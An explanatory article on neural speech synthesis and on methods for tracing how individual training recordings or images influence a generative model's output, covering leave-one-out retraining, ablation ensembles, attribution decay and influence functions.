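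Each update of this WaveNet combined the gradients of 128 examples. The training algorithm, Adam, scaled each step according to earlier gradients, so the size of one recording's update depended on the batches before it. The final parameters were a moving average that gave each new version a weight of 0.01%, in effect blending roughly the last 10,000 versions. The WaveNet also trained on spectrograms predicted by the other network, so a recording could affect it both directly and through those predictions.

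### Why the field changed

Van den Oord and colleagues compared WaveNet with two older methods, building all three English synthesizers from the same 24.6 hours of speech by one professional speaker. Listeners rated the naturalness of sentences from outside the training data on a scale from 1 to 5. WaveNet scored 4.21, and one of the older methods, a hybrid unit selection system, scored 3.86.

Tacotron 2 was also trained on 24.6 hours of speech from one professional speaker. Shen and colleagues compared it with a parametric system and a unit selection system that Google had used in its products.

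| System | WaveNet test | Tacotron 2 test |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric | 3.67 | 3.49 |
| Unit selection | 3.86 | 4.17 |
| WaveNet | 4.21 | 4.34 |
| Tacotron 2 | not tested | 4.53 |
| Real recordings | 4.55 | 4.58 |

The scores are comparable only within each test, as the two results for unit selection show. In the first test, WaveNet closed about half the gap between unit selection and real speech. The two systems used the same recordings, so the improvement must have come from the method. In a direct comparison, listeners preferred WaveNet 49.3% of the time and unit selection 20.1% of the time, and otherwise had no preference.

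Tacotron 2's speech scored close to recordings of real speech, but Shen and colleagues caution that some phrases and common words occurred in both the training and test sentences, which may have raised its score. In direct comparisons, listeners slightly preferred the recordings, mostly because Tacotron 2 sometimes mispronounced words.

WaveNet also outscored unit selection in Mandarin, 4.08 to 3.47, and unit selection did worse there than the parametric system. For *Multi-task WaveNet*, Gu and Kang (2018) at Baidu built synthesizers from 16.2 hours of one Chinese speaker and 2.1 hours of another. Listeners preferred WaveNet to unit selection in both cases, by a much wider margin with the smaller set. Only five people took part in each comparison, but the pattern makes sense. With little speech to choose from, unit selection often has to join pieces that fit badly, whereas a network can generate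 sounds in contexts that the speaker never recorded.

These tests are old, but they explain why developers gave up a method that came with a complete list of sources. According to King, neural vocoders finally made joining recorded waveforms obsolete, although some devices still use hybrid unit selection because it needs little computing power.

### Many speakers in one network

In another experiment, van den Oord and colleagues trained one WaveNet on 44 hours of speech from 109 people, or about 24 minutes each. They gave it a number identifying the speaker but no text, so it produced invented words, with realistic intonation, in any of the 109 voices. It also imitated the sounds of the speakers' breathing and mouth movements and the acoustics of their recordings.

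The network predicted held-out recordings better when it was trained on multiple speakers than on a single speaker. Van den Oord and colleagues took this as a sign that the network used a shared internal representation across speakers. The evidence is indirect, since they did not measure which speakers helped which others, but it is consistent with how the network works.

Each layer calculates sums of the form

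W∗x + Vᵀh

where x is the signal from the layer below, and W and V are parameters. Here h is a list of 109 numbers, all 0 except for a 1 in the position of the requested speaker. Multiplying by h therefore picks out the row of V that belongs to that speaker. If the request is for speaker 40, the network uses row 40 of V and the same W as for everyone else.

Only speaker 40's recordings update row 40, but each update depends on the value of W at the time, and recordings from all 109 speakers adjust W. Row 40 therefore also depends on the other speakers' recordings. Deleting row 40 would prevent users from selecting that voice, but the speaker's effect on W would remain and might still affect the other 108 voices.

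The number in the request thus reliably records which voice someone asked for, but it is weak evidence of whose recordings helped produce that voice. A payment scheme based on it would pay speaker 40 for every sentence in that voice and pay the other speakers nothing, even though the improvement on held-out speech suggests that the speakers' recordings improved one another's voices. In unit selection, a request for speaker 40 would have searched only that person's recordings.

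### Cloning a voice from a short clip

With unit selection, each new voice required a new database, as *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) notes. A neural synthesizer can instead imitate a new voice from a reference clip of a few seconds. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Whispers*, write the output of such a system as

s = F(t, r; θ)

where t is the text, r the reference clip and θ the parameters. The text and the clip are small inputs that a service can store with every output. Everything that came from the training set is in θ.

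An early approach, in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, uses a separate network called a speaker encoder to reduce the clip to 256 numbers describing the voice, which the synthesizer then works from. The encoder learned from 36 million voice-search recordings by 18,000 people, but the synthesizer never trained on them.

The encoder's training recordings still affected the cloned voices. When the encoder was trained on 2,400 people instead of 18,000, listeners rated the clones less similar to the real voices, at 2.43 against 3.03 out of 5. The two sets of recordings also differed in kind, so the number of people may not account for the whole difference. The encoder had learned only from North American accents, and some clones of speakers from a mostly British collection came out with the wrong accent, which a list of the synthesizer's own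 training recordings would not explain.

The current form of cloning goes back to VALL-E, a Microsoft system that Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, trained on 60,000 hours of audiobooks read by about 7,000 people. It treats speech much as a language model treats text:

1. A codec, a program that compresses audio, converts the reference clip into codes. Each second becomes 75 time steps with eight codes each, and each code is one of 1,024 possibilities. Three seconds of speech become 1,800 codes.
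2. The system converts the clip's transcript and the new text into phonemes and puts them in a row.
3. One network continues the clip's series of codes, adding the first code of each new time step one after another. Another network fills in the remaining seven.
4. The codec turns the new codes into sound.

The clip has a large effect on how closely VALL-E matches a speaker's voice. Wang and colleagues scored the similarity between two voices from −1 to 1. Real recordings of the same person scored 0.754, and VALL-E's imitations scored 0.585. Withholding the clip from the first network lowered the imitations' score to 0.236, even though the second network still received it.

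This kind of test requires no retraining, because one can replace the clip, keep the text and the random draws the same, and compare the results. The clip is not strictly a source recording, because the system generates new codes instead of copying the clip's sound, but its influence is far easier to measure than that of a training example. A complete log would also need the model version and the random seed, which fixes the draws. With a different seed, the same text and clip can produce speech with a different speed and emphasis.

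The training set is much harder to infer from the output, and a good imitation of a person's voice is weak evidence that the person was in it. Wang and colleagues tested VALL-E on 108 speakers it had not trained on and compared it with YourTTS, an older system that had trained on 97 of them. With ten-second clips, VALL-E's imitations scored 0.484 for similarity and YourTTS's scored 0.394.

The output does reflect more general features of the training data. VALL-E did worse on speakers with varied accents, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a shortage of such speakers in the audiobooks. A listener could perhaps guess from this that the training set lacked certain accents, but not which 7,000 people were in it.

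Newer systems use the clip in several ways. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) describes CosyVoice 3, in which a language model first generates codes. Another network then turns them into a spectrogram, using the clip's codes and spectrogram and a numerical description of the speaker. Qwen3-TTS can either continue from the clip and its transcript or use only a description of the speaker.

A clip can pass on rhythm and intonation as well as the sound of a voice. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), a test of Qwen3-TTS, mostly paired each sentence with a clip of a different sentence so that the system could not copy the original's rhythm and intonation. If the sentences had been the same, the evaluation would have credited the system with patterns that were already in the clip.

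### From hours to millions of hours

| System | Published | Speech in training (hours) | What the main network predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaveNet, English voice | 2016 | 24.6 | samples |
| Tacotron 2 | 2017 | 24.6 | spectrograms, then samples |
| VALL-E | 2023 | 60,000 | codes |
| Qwen3-TTS | 2026 | over 5 million | codes |
| ZONOS2 | 2026 | 6.2 million | codes |

The figure for Qwen3-TTS comes from *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026). *Beyond the Benchmark* tested the version with 1.7 billion parameters, along with three smaller cloning systems, Chatterbox, XTTS-v2 and F5-TTS, which have between 336 and 518 million. Unlike Qwen3-TTS, which generates one code after another, F5-TTS generates a whole spectrogram together.

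*ZONOS2 Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters. The previous version had 1.6 billion and was trained on 200,000 hours of audio. The new training set includes podcasts, audiobooks, conversations and speech from the web, and would take about 700 years to play. A five-second recording makes up about one part in 18,000 of Tacotron 2's training set, but only about one part in 4.5 billion of ZONOS2's. The recording's influence doesn't necessarily shrink by the same proportion, because developers can give some collections more weight than others.

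Saving every update would be impractical at this scale, because a single copy of 8 billion numbers takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, and training involves a great many updates.

ZONOS2 uses only about 900 million of its parameters at a time. Most of its layers contain several alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each step of the sequence to one or two of them. Nothing in this design reserves an expert for a particular speaker's contribution. The router selects experts again at every step, and training encourages equal use of all of them. The main stage of training also used no speaker labels, so anyone who wanted to trace an output by speaker would first have to work out who was speaking in 6.2 million hours of audio.

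A speaker encoder converts the reference clip into a list of 2,048 numbers for ZONOS2. These numbers contain information about the clip's words, pauses and background noise as well as the voice, so Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues reduced them to 1,024 with a formula that keeps differences between speakers and suppresses differences between recordings of the same speaker. They derived the formula from speech with speaker labels, so another set of recordings also affects how the system represents the clip.

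The encoder and the codec both came from earlier work, and such borrowing is common. King reports that a neural vocoder's popularity depends heavily on whether a trained version is freely available, because training one is expensive. A full list of the recordings behind an output would have to include the training data for every borrowed component, some of which the developer may never have had.

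Much of the speech in these training sets is collected automatically. King describes company systems that download videos, podcasts and audiobooks, cut them into segments, discard poor audio and transcribe the rest by machine. A segment can still be traced to its source if the system stores the original address and time with it. If the system discards these details, even the developer may be unable to tell whether a particular recording was in the training set.

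*VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026), which describes another cloning system, recommends that any release of the model document the source of its training data and the speakers' consent. Such documentation could show whether a recording was used in training and whether the speaker agreed to it, but not how much the recording influenced a particular output.

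## Removing training data to see what changes

The most direct way to find out what a recording contributed to a neural synthesizer is to train the synthesizer again without it. Researchers call the resulting change in the output the leave-one-out effect. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, define it as

effect of z = m(θ(D)) − m(θ(D without z))

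Here D is the training set and z is one example in it. The parameters that result from training on D are θ(D), and m is the measurement of interest, such as the length of a vowel or the loss on a sentence. In the "ah" synthesizer that settles at the average of its three recordings, the effect of Carla's recording is 120 − 110 = 10 milliseconds.

Influence functions and many other methods that score examples without retraining estimate this number, so researchers judge them by how well they predict the results of retraining.

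### Cost and noise

Measuring the effect of every example takes one training run per example, plus one on the full set. Tacotron 2's 24.6 hours of speech, cut into five-second recordings, would require about 18,000 runs. Training the finished model a little longer without the example takes less computation, but *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) warns that the result may reflect the extra training instead of the missing example.

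Retraining results also vary from run to run, because training usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order. The "ah" synthesizer that trains once on each recording ended at 131.25 milliseconds with the order Ana, Ben, Carla, and at 116.25 with the reverse order. Over all possible orders, the output averages 123.75 with Carla's recording and 120 without it, so her recording raises the output by 3.75 on average. But if one run with her recording uses the order Carla, Ben, Ana and gives 116.25, and one run without it uses the order Ana, Ben and gives 122.5, her recording appears to lower the output.

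Real networks have the same problem. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021), leave-one-out scores barely correlated between runs that differed only in their random starting parameters or the order of the data. *f-INE* (2025) points out that data deleted because it had little influence in one run may matter in the next.

In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) measured how large the noise is. They trained an image classifier 40 times on each of 300 random halves of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, for a total of 12,000 models. For a typical test image, chance caused 3.43 times as much variance as the choice of half. For two language models, it caused only 0.19 and 0.39 times as much, probably because those runs started from an already trained model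 instead of random parameters.

Removing one picture changes far less than swapping half of them. If the effects of single pictures simply added up, the noise in one run would be about 200 times the typical effect of one picture, based on the CIFAR-10 figures. Averaging the noise down to the size of that effect would take more than 40,000 runs.

For this reason, researchers often test attribution methods on random halves of the training data. The linear datamodeling score measures how well a method predicts the ranking of outputs from models trained on different halves. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023), for example, tested attributions for image generators with five models trained on each of 100 random halves. A good score shows that a method predicts the combined effect of thousands of examples, but it is weaker evidence that the method is right about any one of them. *Training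 Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* reports that scores drop significantly when the test removes a single example.

Keeping everything else about the two runs the same reduces the noise. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing each of 50 examples, one at a time, from the training data of a small language model, and repeated this with 50 random seeds. For each seed, it compared one model trained on all the data with 50 models that each lacked one example. All 51 started from the same parameters and were trained on the remaining examples in the same batches. Even this small experiment took 2,550 training runs.

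Averaging over training runs can also hide an effect. In a small artificial task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training example whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. Similarly, removing a recording might make a synthesizer's pronunciation of a rare name less consistent across runs without changing the average pronunciation much.

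### Switching off part of a model

*Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024) describes a way to remove training data from a diffusion model without retraining. Diffusion models start from random noise and turn it into an image in many small steps. At each step, a network predicts how much of the current image is noise. Dai and Gifford replaced that network with an ensemble of networks, each trained on a different part of the training set, and averaged their predictions. To remove an image, they switched off every network that had trained on it and generated again from the same starting noise.

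This works only if switching off those components does not remove other images as well. Dai and Gifford therefore give each source a code of 0s and 1s, with a 1 for every component that trains on it. A source can be a single image, or all the images of one person or by one artist. The smallest useful case has four components and six sources, each with two 1s in its code:

| Source | Code | Components that train on it | Components left after removing A |
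|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1100 | 1 and 2 | none |
| B | 1010 | 1 and 3 | 3 |
| C | 1001 | 1 and 4 | 4 |
| D | 0110 | 2 and 3 | 3 |
| E | 0101 | 2 and 4 | 4 |
| F | 0011 | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 |

Removing A switches off components 1 and 2. The other two components never trained on A, and between them they trained on every other source. The same holds for removing any other source, because no two sources have the same pair of components, so switching off one pair leaves every other source with at least one active component that trained on it.

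Larger ensembles follow the same rule, as long as all the codes are different and have the same number of 1s. With 22 components and eleven 1s in each code, there are 705,432 possible codes. So Dai and Gifford could study 50,000 separate removals by training 22 networks instead of the 50,001 that retraining would have required.

The removal is exact in the sense that no remaining component has trained on the source. But it also switches off two of the four components and changes the balance among the other sources. Once A is removed, both remaining components have trained on F, but only one has trained on B. If the image changes, the cause may be the loss of A or the loss of two components. If it hardly changes, neither loss mattered much, so this method gives better evidence for a small influence than for a large one.

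Removal may not be exact if the model uses a component that was trained elsewhere. Some of the ensembles compressed images with a network from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and that network was trained on a vast collection that may have included the removed images. To avoid this problem, Dai and Gifford trained their own compression network on separate photographs for two ensembles of celebrity photographs. A speech version would have the same problem if it used a pretrained codec or speaker encoder.

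Once the ensemble exists, one can regenerate an image without each source in turn. Dai and Gifford define the counterfactual radius as the largest change that any of these removals causes:

r(y) = max over all sources s of d(y, y without s)

where y is the generated image and d is a measure of distance between images. In the averaging version of the "ah" synthesizer, removing Ana, Ben or Carla changes the output by 10, 0 or 10 milliseconds, so its radius is 10.

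### Attribution decay

Dai and Gifford published a larger study in *Nature Communications* in August 2026. According to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), they trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and more than 160,000 images from seven public collections. The radius shrank as the training set grew, following an inverse power law in which each doubling of the set reduced the radius by the same proportion. They call this attribution decay.

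The 2024 preprint covers 23 ensembles. Its largest training set held 162,770 photographs of 8,192 celebrities, and each removal took out all the photographs of one person, about 20 on average. Dai and Gifford extrapolated to 100 million training images and predicted a radius too small to see. But few outputs support the trend at the upper end, because they generated 100 images from most ensembles and only six from each of the two with 50,000 separate sources.

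Few outputs stayed exactly the same no matter which source was removed. The preprint describes an ensemble that generated 3,731 handwritten digits with only black or white pixels. Each source was a random batch of about 316 training digits, and 14 of the generated digits did not change by a single pixel whichever source was missing.

Much of the decay is expected from averaging. If the "ah" synthesizer learns from 30 recordings instead of three, with ten each of 100, 120 and 140 milliseconds, the average is still 120. But removing any one recording now changes it by at most 0.69 milliseconds. With 3,000 recordings in the same proportions, the radius is 0.007 milliseconds.

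A neural network does more than average its examples, so the trend still needed testing. MIT reports that Dai and Gifford repeated the experiment at small scale by retraining 1,282 separate models and found the same decay. Retraining was a useful check because an ensemble averages many predictions, which might itself dilute each source's influence. The decay also persisted when they removed a fixed fraction of the data, when the models worked from text prompts, and with four measures of similarity.

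The preprint's evidence was less uniform. The trend was very clear when Dai and Gifford compared images pixel by pixel (p < 0.00000001), but on two of the four measures meant to match human perception, it could have been due to chance (p = 0.06 and 0.14). MIT describes the 2026 result as statistically significant for both pixels and meaning, which suggests that the later study strengthened the evidence.

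In the preprint, Dai and Gifford also compared ablation with retraining on 384 images, using 385 retrained models. For each of 1,024 outputs, they checked whether the eight most influential training images included any of the eight that looked most like the output. The two sets overlapped for 272 outputs with ablation and 283 with retraining, compared with about 159 expected by chance. The two methods therefore gave similar overlap rates, but this does not show that they identify the same images as influential.

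### From single removals to responsibility

Dai argues that if removing a piece of data leaves the output unchanged, that piece did not affect the output. If this is true of every piece, he told MIT, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any of them. The preprint describes each unchanged image as a certificate that the generator did not need the missing source.

The certificate shows that no single recording is needed, but not that the recordings aren't responsible for the output. In the synthesizer with 3,000 recordings, removing any one changes the output by at most 0.007 milliseconds. But removing all 1,000 of the 140-millisecond recordings lowers it from 120 to 110 milliseconds, as removing Carla's did when there were only three recordings. Together, the long recordings are as responsible as Carla's was, but that responsibility is now spread over a thousand of them.

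The effect also depends on which recordings are removed together. Removing a random third of the 3,000 would hardly change the average, because that third would contain short, medium and long vowels in nearly equal numbers, whereas removing the third with the longest vowels changes it by 10 milliseconds. The black-and-white digits that survived the removal of 316 random training images might well have changed if those images had all shown the same digit in the same style.

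Dai and Gifford found that removing a group of related images can affect what a model generates. In a preliminary test for the preprint, they removed all the training images of one class, such as a particular digit, from models that generated digits or clothes. With both ablation and retraining, the models generally produced that class less often.

Near-duplicates are a practical version of this problem. Paul Melcher, who has long worked in image licensing, argues in Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources* that removing a file does not remove the work, because a famous painting survives in other photographs, crops and descriptions. Dai accepts something similar. He told Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, that a model trained without any of David Hockney's paintings could still produce something like *A Bigger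 Splash* if traces of it, such as parodies, remained in the data. The painting would then still be a cause of the output, even though the original file was not needed to produce it.

Removing images in groups, by person or artist, also removes some of these copies. Melcher describes two examples from the journal article. Removing everything by the painter Robert Campin substantially changed an image from a model trained on 1,336 artworks. Removing everything by Thomas Jones left an image from a model trained on 50,000 artworks essentially unchanged, even though the closest match in the training set was his. Removing a whole group gives stronger evidence than removing a single file, but other artists may have painted similar scenes in a similar style.

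In such cases one cause can replace another. *Integrated Influence* (2025) explains that removing an example takes away only the information unique to it, because the remaining examples preserve what it shared with them. If a training set holds the same audiobook under two file names, deleting either file may change almost nothing, so a leave-one-out test could miss the influence of both. The effect would show only if both were deleted. Similarly, in the unit selection synthesizer, the "s" in "safe" mattered only once "sudden" had been removed.

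Dai and Gifford acknowledge in the preprint that they did not test combinations of sources. Their design makes such tests hard. In the example with four components, removing A and B switches off components 1, 2 and 3, which also removes D. Removing A and F switches off all four. Even with 22 components, each trained on half the sources, removing ten sources at random would usually switch off every component.

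One can plan for a group by giving all its members the same code before training, but only if one knows in advance which groups will matter. For image generators, *GUDA* instead estimates the effect of removing a group by briefly training the finished model further, rather than retraining from scratch. This makes it practical to test more groups, but the results are approximate.

### Scale and the legal argument

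By Melcher's estimate, commercial image generators train on around a billion images, roughly 6,000 times as many as the largest ensemble. If the power law continues to that scale, a typical image will have even less influence. But a trend in typical outputs is weak evidence about exceptional ones, and large generators do occasionally reproduce a training image almost exactly. Melcher also reports a conjecture from the journal article that influence decays because large training sets contain the same features many times. If so, removing duplicates before training, which developers do partly to prevent near-exact copying, could make the remaining images more influential.

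Much of the interest in the result is legal. Copyright infringement normally requires access to the original work, and the preprint suggests that a model can produce an unattributable output without access to any given piece of training data. Gifford told MIT that such outputs raise questions about fair use and how authors get paid. He wants companies to adopt the method to show that their outputs do not derive from particular people or works. Melcher objects that this would turn large-scale copying into a legal defense. Dai himself calls it ironic that "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is".

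The argument depends on treating each copyright owner separately. Dai conceded to Yavuz that if every artist withdrew their work, the model would not exist. A company could therefore show each artist in turn that it could have made the output without their work, even though it could not have done so without the work of artists as a group. Yavuz adds that even if an output could not be attributed, that would not settle whether the company was entitled to copy the works for training.

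Some press reports claimed more than the experiments showed. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) suggested that an output might still resemble a Picasso after all of Picasso's work was removed from the training data. That is possible if the remaining data contains imitations, but then the imitations would be the source of the resemblance.

The result weakens resemblance as evidence. In the preprint, models trained on 8,192 digits produced some digits that closely matched a training image, yet removing that image made no visible difference. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that reliable attribution would show whether a similarity came from copying or coincidence. He expects attribution to fail for the models people care about, which would leave courts needing other ways to assess copying.

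### One utterance and one speaker

Dai and Gifford tested images, so applying their results to speech is an extrapolation. The extrapolation is safest for a single utterance in a very large training set. Removing five seconds from ZONOS2's 6.2 million hours of training data would probably have no detectable effect on an ordinary generated sentence. An utterance might matter more if it contained the only example of a rare name, or if the training set included it many times.

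The effect of removing a whole speaker should depend on how many similar speakers remain. VALL-E learned from about 7,000 audiobook narrators, close to the number of people in the largest celebrity ensemble. If the results for those photographs also hold for speech, removing one narrator would change most cloned voices only slightly. But if only a few narrators had a certain accent, each might have a larger influence on speech in that accent, and removing all of them could have a large effect even if removing any one did not.

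The WaveNet trained on 109 speakers could not generate speaker 40's voice without that speaker's recordings. Tacotron 2 was trained on one woman's recordings, so removing them would leave no data to train the synthesizer.

Random sampling in some systems would also complicate the measurement. VALL-E draws codes at random, and each draw affects the codes that follow. If removing an utterance changes one probability slightly, the same random seed may still produce a different code, and then a different reading of the rest of the sentence. Comparing one output from each model could therefore exaggerate the utterance's influence. A fairer test would generate the sentence many times with each model and compare the two sets of readings.

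Even perfectly removing a speaker's data might not protect their voice, since cloning systems can imitate people they never trained on. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a synthesizer to speak in randomly varying voices when given clips of a chosen person. They used that person's recordings to teach it which voice to avoid.

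## Influence functions: estimating the effect of removal

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect from the trained model, without retraining. Statisticians devised the method in the 1970s to measure how much a single observation affects an estimate, and Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) derives it by slightly changing the weight of one training example, calculating how the optimal parameters change, and then calculating how that affects the output.

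### The derivation

Let θ* be the parameters with the lowest average loss over n training examples. Add a small extra weight ε to the loss of one example, z, and find the best parameters again:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimizes (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

If ε is 0, nothing changes. If ε is −1/n, the extra term cancels z's share of the average, which amounts to removing z.

At the lowest point of a smooth loss the gradient is zero, so

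(1/n) Σᵢ ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

This has to stay true as ε changes. Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to 0 gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss. Each entry gives how fast the slope for one parameter changes as another parameter increases. In a model with a single parameter, H is one number, the curvature of the loss. The formula divides by the curvature because the same push moves a parameter less in a steep, narrow valley than in a wide, shallow one.

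The last step multiplies each parameter's movement by the slope of the measurement m with respect to that parameter, and adds up the results. Setting ε to −1/n gives the estimated change in m when z is removed. The effect of z, defined earlier as m with z minus m without it, has the opposite sign:

estimated effect of z = −(1/n) ∇m(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

A positive effect means that z raises m. For language models, m is usually the loss on one chosen output, the query, and a helpful example lowers that loss. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore flip the sign and drop the constant 1/n:

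score of z = ∇L(query, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The scores below follow this convention. A positive score means that removing z should make the model worse at producing the query. Some papers write the formula with a minus sign, so a reader has to check the convention before concluding that an example helped or harmed.

### The mean of four numbers

Taking the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is equivalent to training a model with one parameter, w, on those numbers, with the loss (w − x)² for each number x. The average loss is lowest at the mean, w = 4. Removing 10 lowers the mean to 2, so the true effect of including 10 is to raise w by 2.

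The second derivative of the average loss is 2, so H = 2. The gradient of the loss on 10, at w = 4, is 2(4 − 10) = −12. The measurement is w itself, so its slope is 1. The estimated effect is −(1/4) × (1/2) × (−12) = 1.5, so the estimated mean after removing 10 is 2.5, while the actual mean is 2.

The error arises because the formula uses a curvature of 2, calculated from all four numbers, but removing 10 reduces the curvature by a quarter, to 1.5. Using 1.5 instead gives exactly the right answer.

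In general, removing x moves the mean by (x − mean)/(n − 1), while the influence function predicts (x − mean)/n. The gap therefore shrinks as the data grow. This table repeats the same four numbers in equal proportions and removes a single 10:

| Numbers in the set | True effect | Estimated effect | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 25% |
| 40 | 0.1538 | 0.15 | 2.5% |
| 400 | 0.01504 | 0.015 | 0.25% |

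More data does not fix the estimate for a large group. The set of 400 contains a hundred 10s. Their estimated effects add up to 1.5, but removing them all lowers the mean by 2, the same 25% shortfall as before. The shortfall depends on the fraction of the data removed. In this respect, the effect of removing one five-second recording from a huge collection is easier to estimate than the effect of removing a speaker who supplied a quarter of it.

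### Where neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that training reached the lowest point of the loss and that the loss curves upward from there in every direction. Both assumptions usually fail for neural networks. Developers stop training before the parameters settle, and in many directions the loss is flat or curves downward, so H has no usable inverse. The standard fix, damping, adds a positive number to the curvature in every direction.

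The "ah" synthesizer that trained once on each recording shows what can go wrong when training stops early. It ended at 131.25 milliseconds, some way from the average of 120 where the loss is lowest. Applying the formula there gives these estimates:

| Recording | True effect (ms) | Influence function (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | −6.25 | −10.42 |
| Ben | −1.25 | −3.75 |
| Carla | +8.75 | +2.92 |

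The formula gets the signs right, but it gives the smallest estimate for Carla's recording, which actually had the largest effect. That recording mattered most because it came last in training, and the formula doesn't include training order. It uses only the distance between each recording and the final output.

Bae and colleagues found in 2022 that the estimate in such networks approximates the proximal Bregman response function instead of leave-one-out retraining, as Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. This function gives the change in the output when one starts from the finished model, changes the weight of one example and lets the parameters adjust, with a penalty for moving far from their present values or from the model's present predictions on the training data. A score therefore describes how sensitive the existing model is to an example, while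 someone who wants a recording deleted is asking about a model that never trained on it.

### Making the Hessian manageable

The smaller of the two model sizes that Sindlinger and colleagues trained has 125 million parameters, so its Hessian would have about 16 quadrillion entries. Even storing one full gradient per training example takes too much space, so they compressed each layer's gradient to 64 × 64 numbers by combining its entries with random plus and minus signs. This roughly preserves how closely two gradients align.

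Gradient similarity, the approximation that takes the least compute, leaves out the Hessian. It compares the directions of gradients at the end of training, which requires one gradient per example plus the comparisons. Without the curvature, even the sign of a score can be wrong. Suppose a model has two parameters with curvatures of 1 and 100, the training example's gradient is (3, 10) and the query's is (2, −1). Gradient similarity gives 3 × 2 − 10 × 1 = −4, so the example appears harmful. Dividing each product by its curvature gives 6/1 − 10/100 = 5.9, so the example is helpful.

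TrackStar, the Google DeepMind method from the fact-tracing experiment, keeps a rough estimate of the curvature. It averages the products of gradient entries over the training examples and gives less weight to directions common to most queries. This takes one additional pass over the training data, and the result only loosely approximates the Hessian.

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) stays closer to the theory. It replaces the Hessian with a related matrix, the Fisher information, which never represents negative curvature. It ignores all interactions between layers and assumes that, within a layer, the inputs are independent of the gradients at the output. Two small matrices can then replace one huge one. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces the number of entries from about 18 trillion to about 18 million. Fitting the two matrices also takes one additional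 pass over the data, but requires far more computation than TrackStar's compressed version.

EK-FAC adds a pass to correct the strength of the curvature in each direction. In a reduced test, Sindlinger and colleagues found that this raised the average precision only from 55.9% to 56.1%, so they used plain K-FAC for their main experiments.

They also scaled every gradient to the same length, as TrackStar does, because otherwise a few examples with very large gradients can dominate the rankings. The resulting scores run from −1 to 1 and can still rank the examples, but they no longer estimate how much the loss would change.

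### Following the training run

Another family of methods, called unrolling, follows an example's effect through the steps of training. Suppose the model used example z at step t of a run with T steps. Its immediate effect on the parameters was the update −η∇L(z, θₜ₋₁), where η is the step size. Every later step changes what remains of that effect:

estimated effect of z = −η ∇m(θ_T)ᵀ (I − ηH_T) … (I − ηHₜ₊₁) ∇L(z, θₜ₋₁)

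Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged, and each H is the Hessian for the examples used at that step. In the "ah" synthesizer, η is 0.25 and H is 2, so each later step halves the earlier effect. Ana's saved update of −25 milliseconds is halved twice, to −6.25. Ben's −2.5 is halved once, to −1.25, and Carla's +8.75 stays the same. The formula gives all three true effects exactly because the curvature here is the same everywhere, which is not the case in a neural network.

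MAGIC replays the training run and differentiates the query's loss backward through every step, which requires a full backward pass through training for each query. SOURCE, the method of *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each. It needs saved copies of the model from each segment but not from each step.

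In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) sort the errors in unrolled estimates into three kinds. Some arise because the formula assumes the wrong training procedure, some because it treats curved changes as straight lines, and a few from rounding and other hardware effects. They attribute most of the first kind to the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates. Existing formulas assumed plain gradient descent, while most developers now use AdamW, a variant of Adam, the algorithm used to train Tacotron 2's WaveNet. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula for AdamW. On the language model GPT-2, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.842 with the true effects, compared with 0.480 for the older formula. On a version of Llama with about a billion parameters, the correlations were 0.665 and 0.330.

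The error from the straight-line approximation grows with the size of the training steps and the number of steps that follow an example, so examples from early in a long run are especially hard to trace. On a small image classifier, the corrected method scored 0.786 with a step size of 0.00001 but only 0.205 with a step size of 0.001.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the main methods in *dattri-LLM*, which shares several authors with that study. They further trained three existing language models on 512 short passages in 16 updates. They repeated the run 50 times, leaving out one passage each time, and measured the loss on 64 other passages, the queries. The table gives each method's rank correlation with those measurements and the seconds it took to score all 64 queries on one processor.

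| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo-3 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.833 (1,265 s) | out of memory | out of memory |
| AdamW version, all parameters | 0.845 (1,137 s) | out of memory | out of memory |
| AdamW version, sampled parameters | 0.762 (28 s) | 0.639 (103 s) | 0.633 (170 s) |
| SOURCE | 0.773 (846 s) | 0.275 (28,026 s) | out of disk space |
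| EK-FAC | 0.664 (17 s) | 0.434 (447 s) | 0.402 (3,444 s) |
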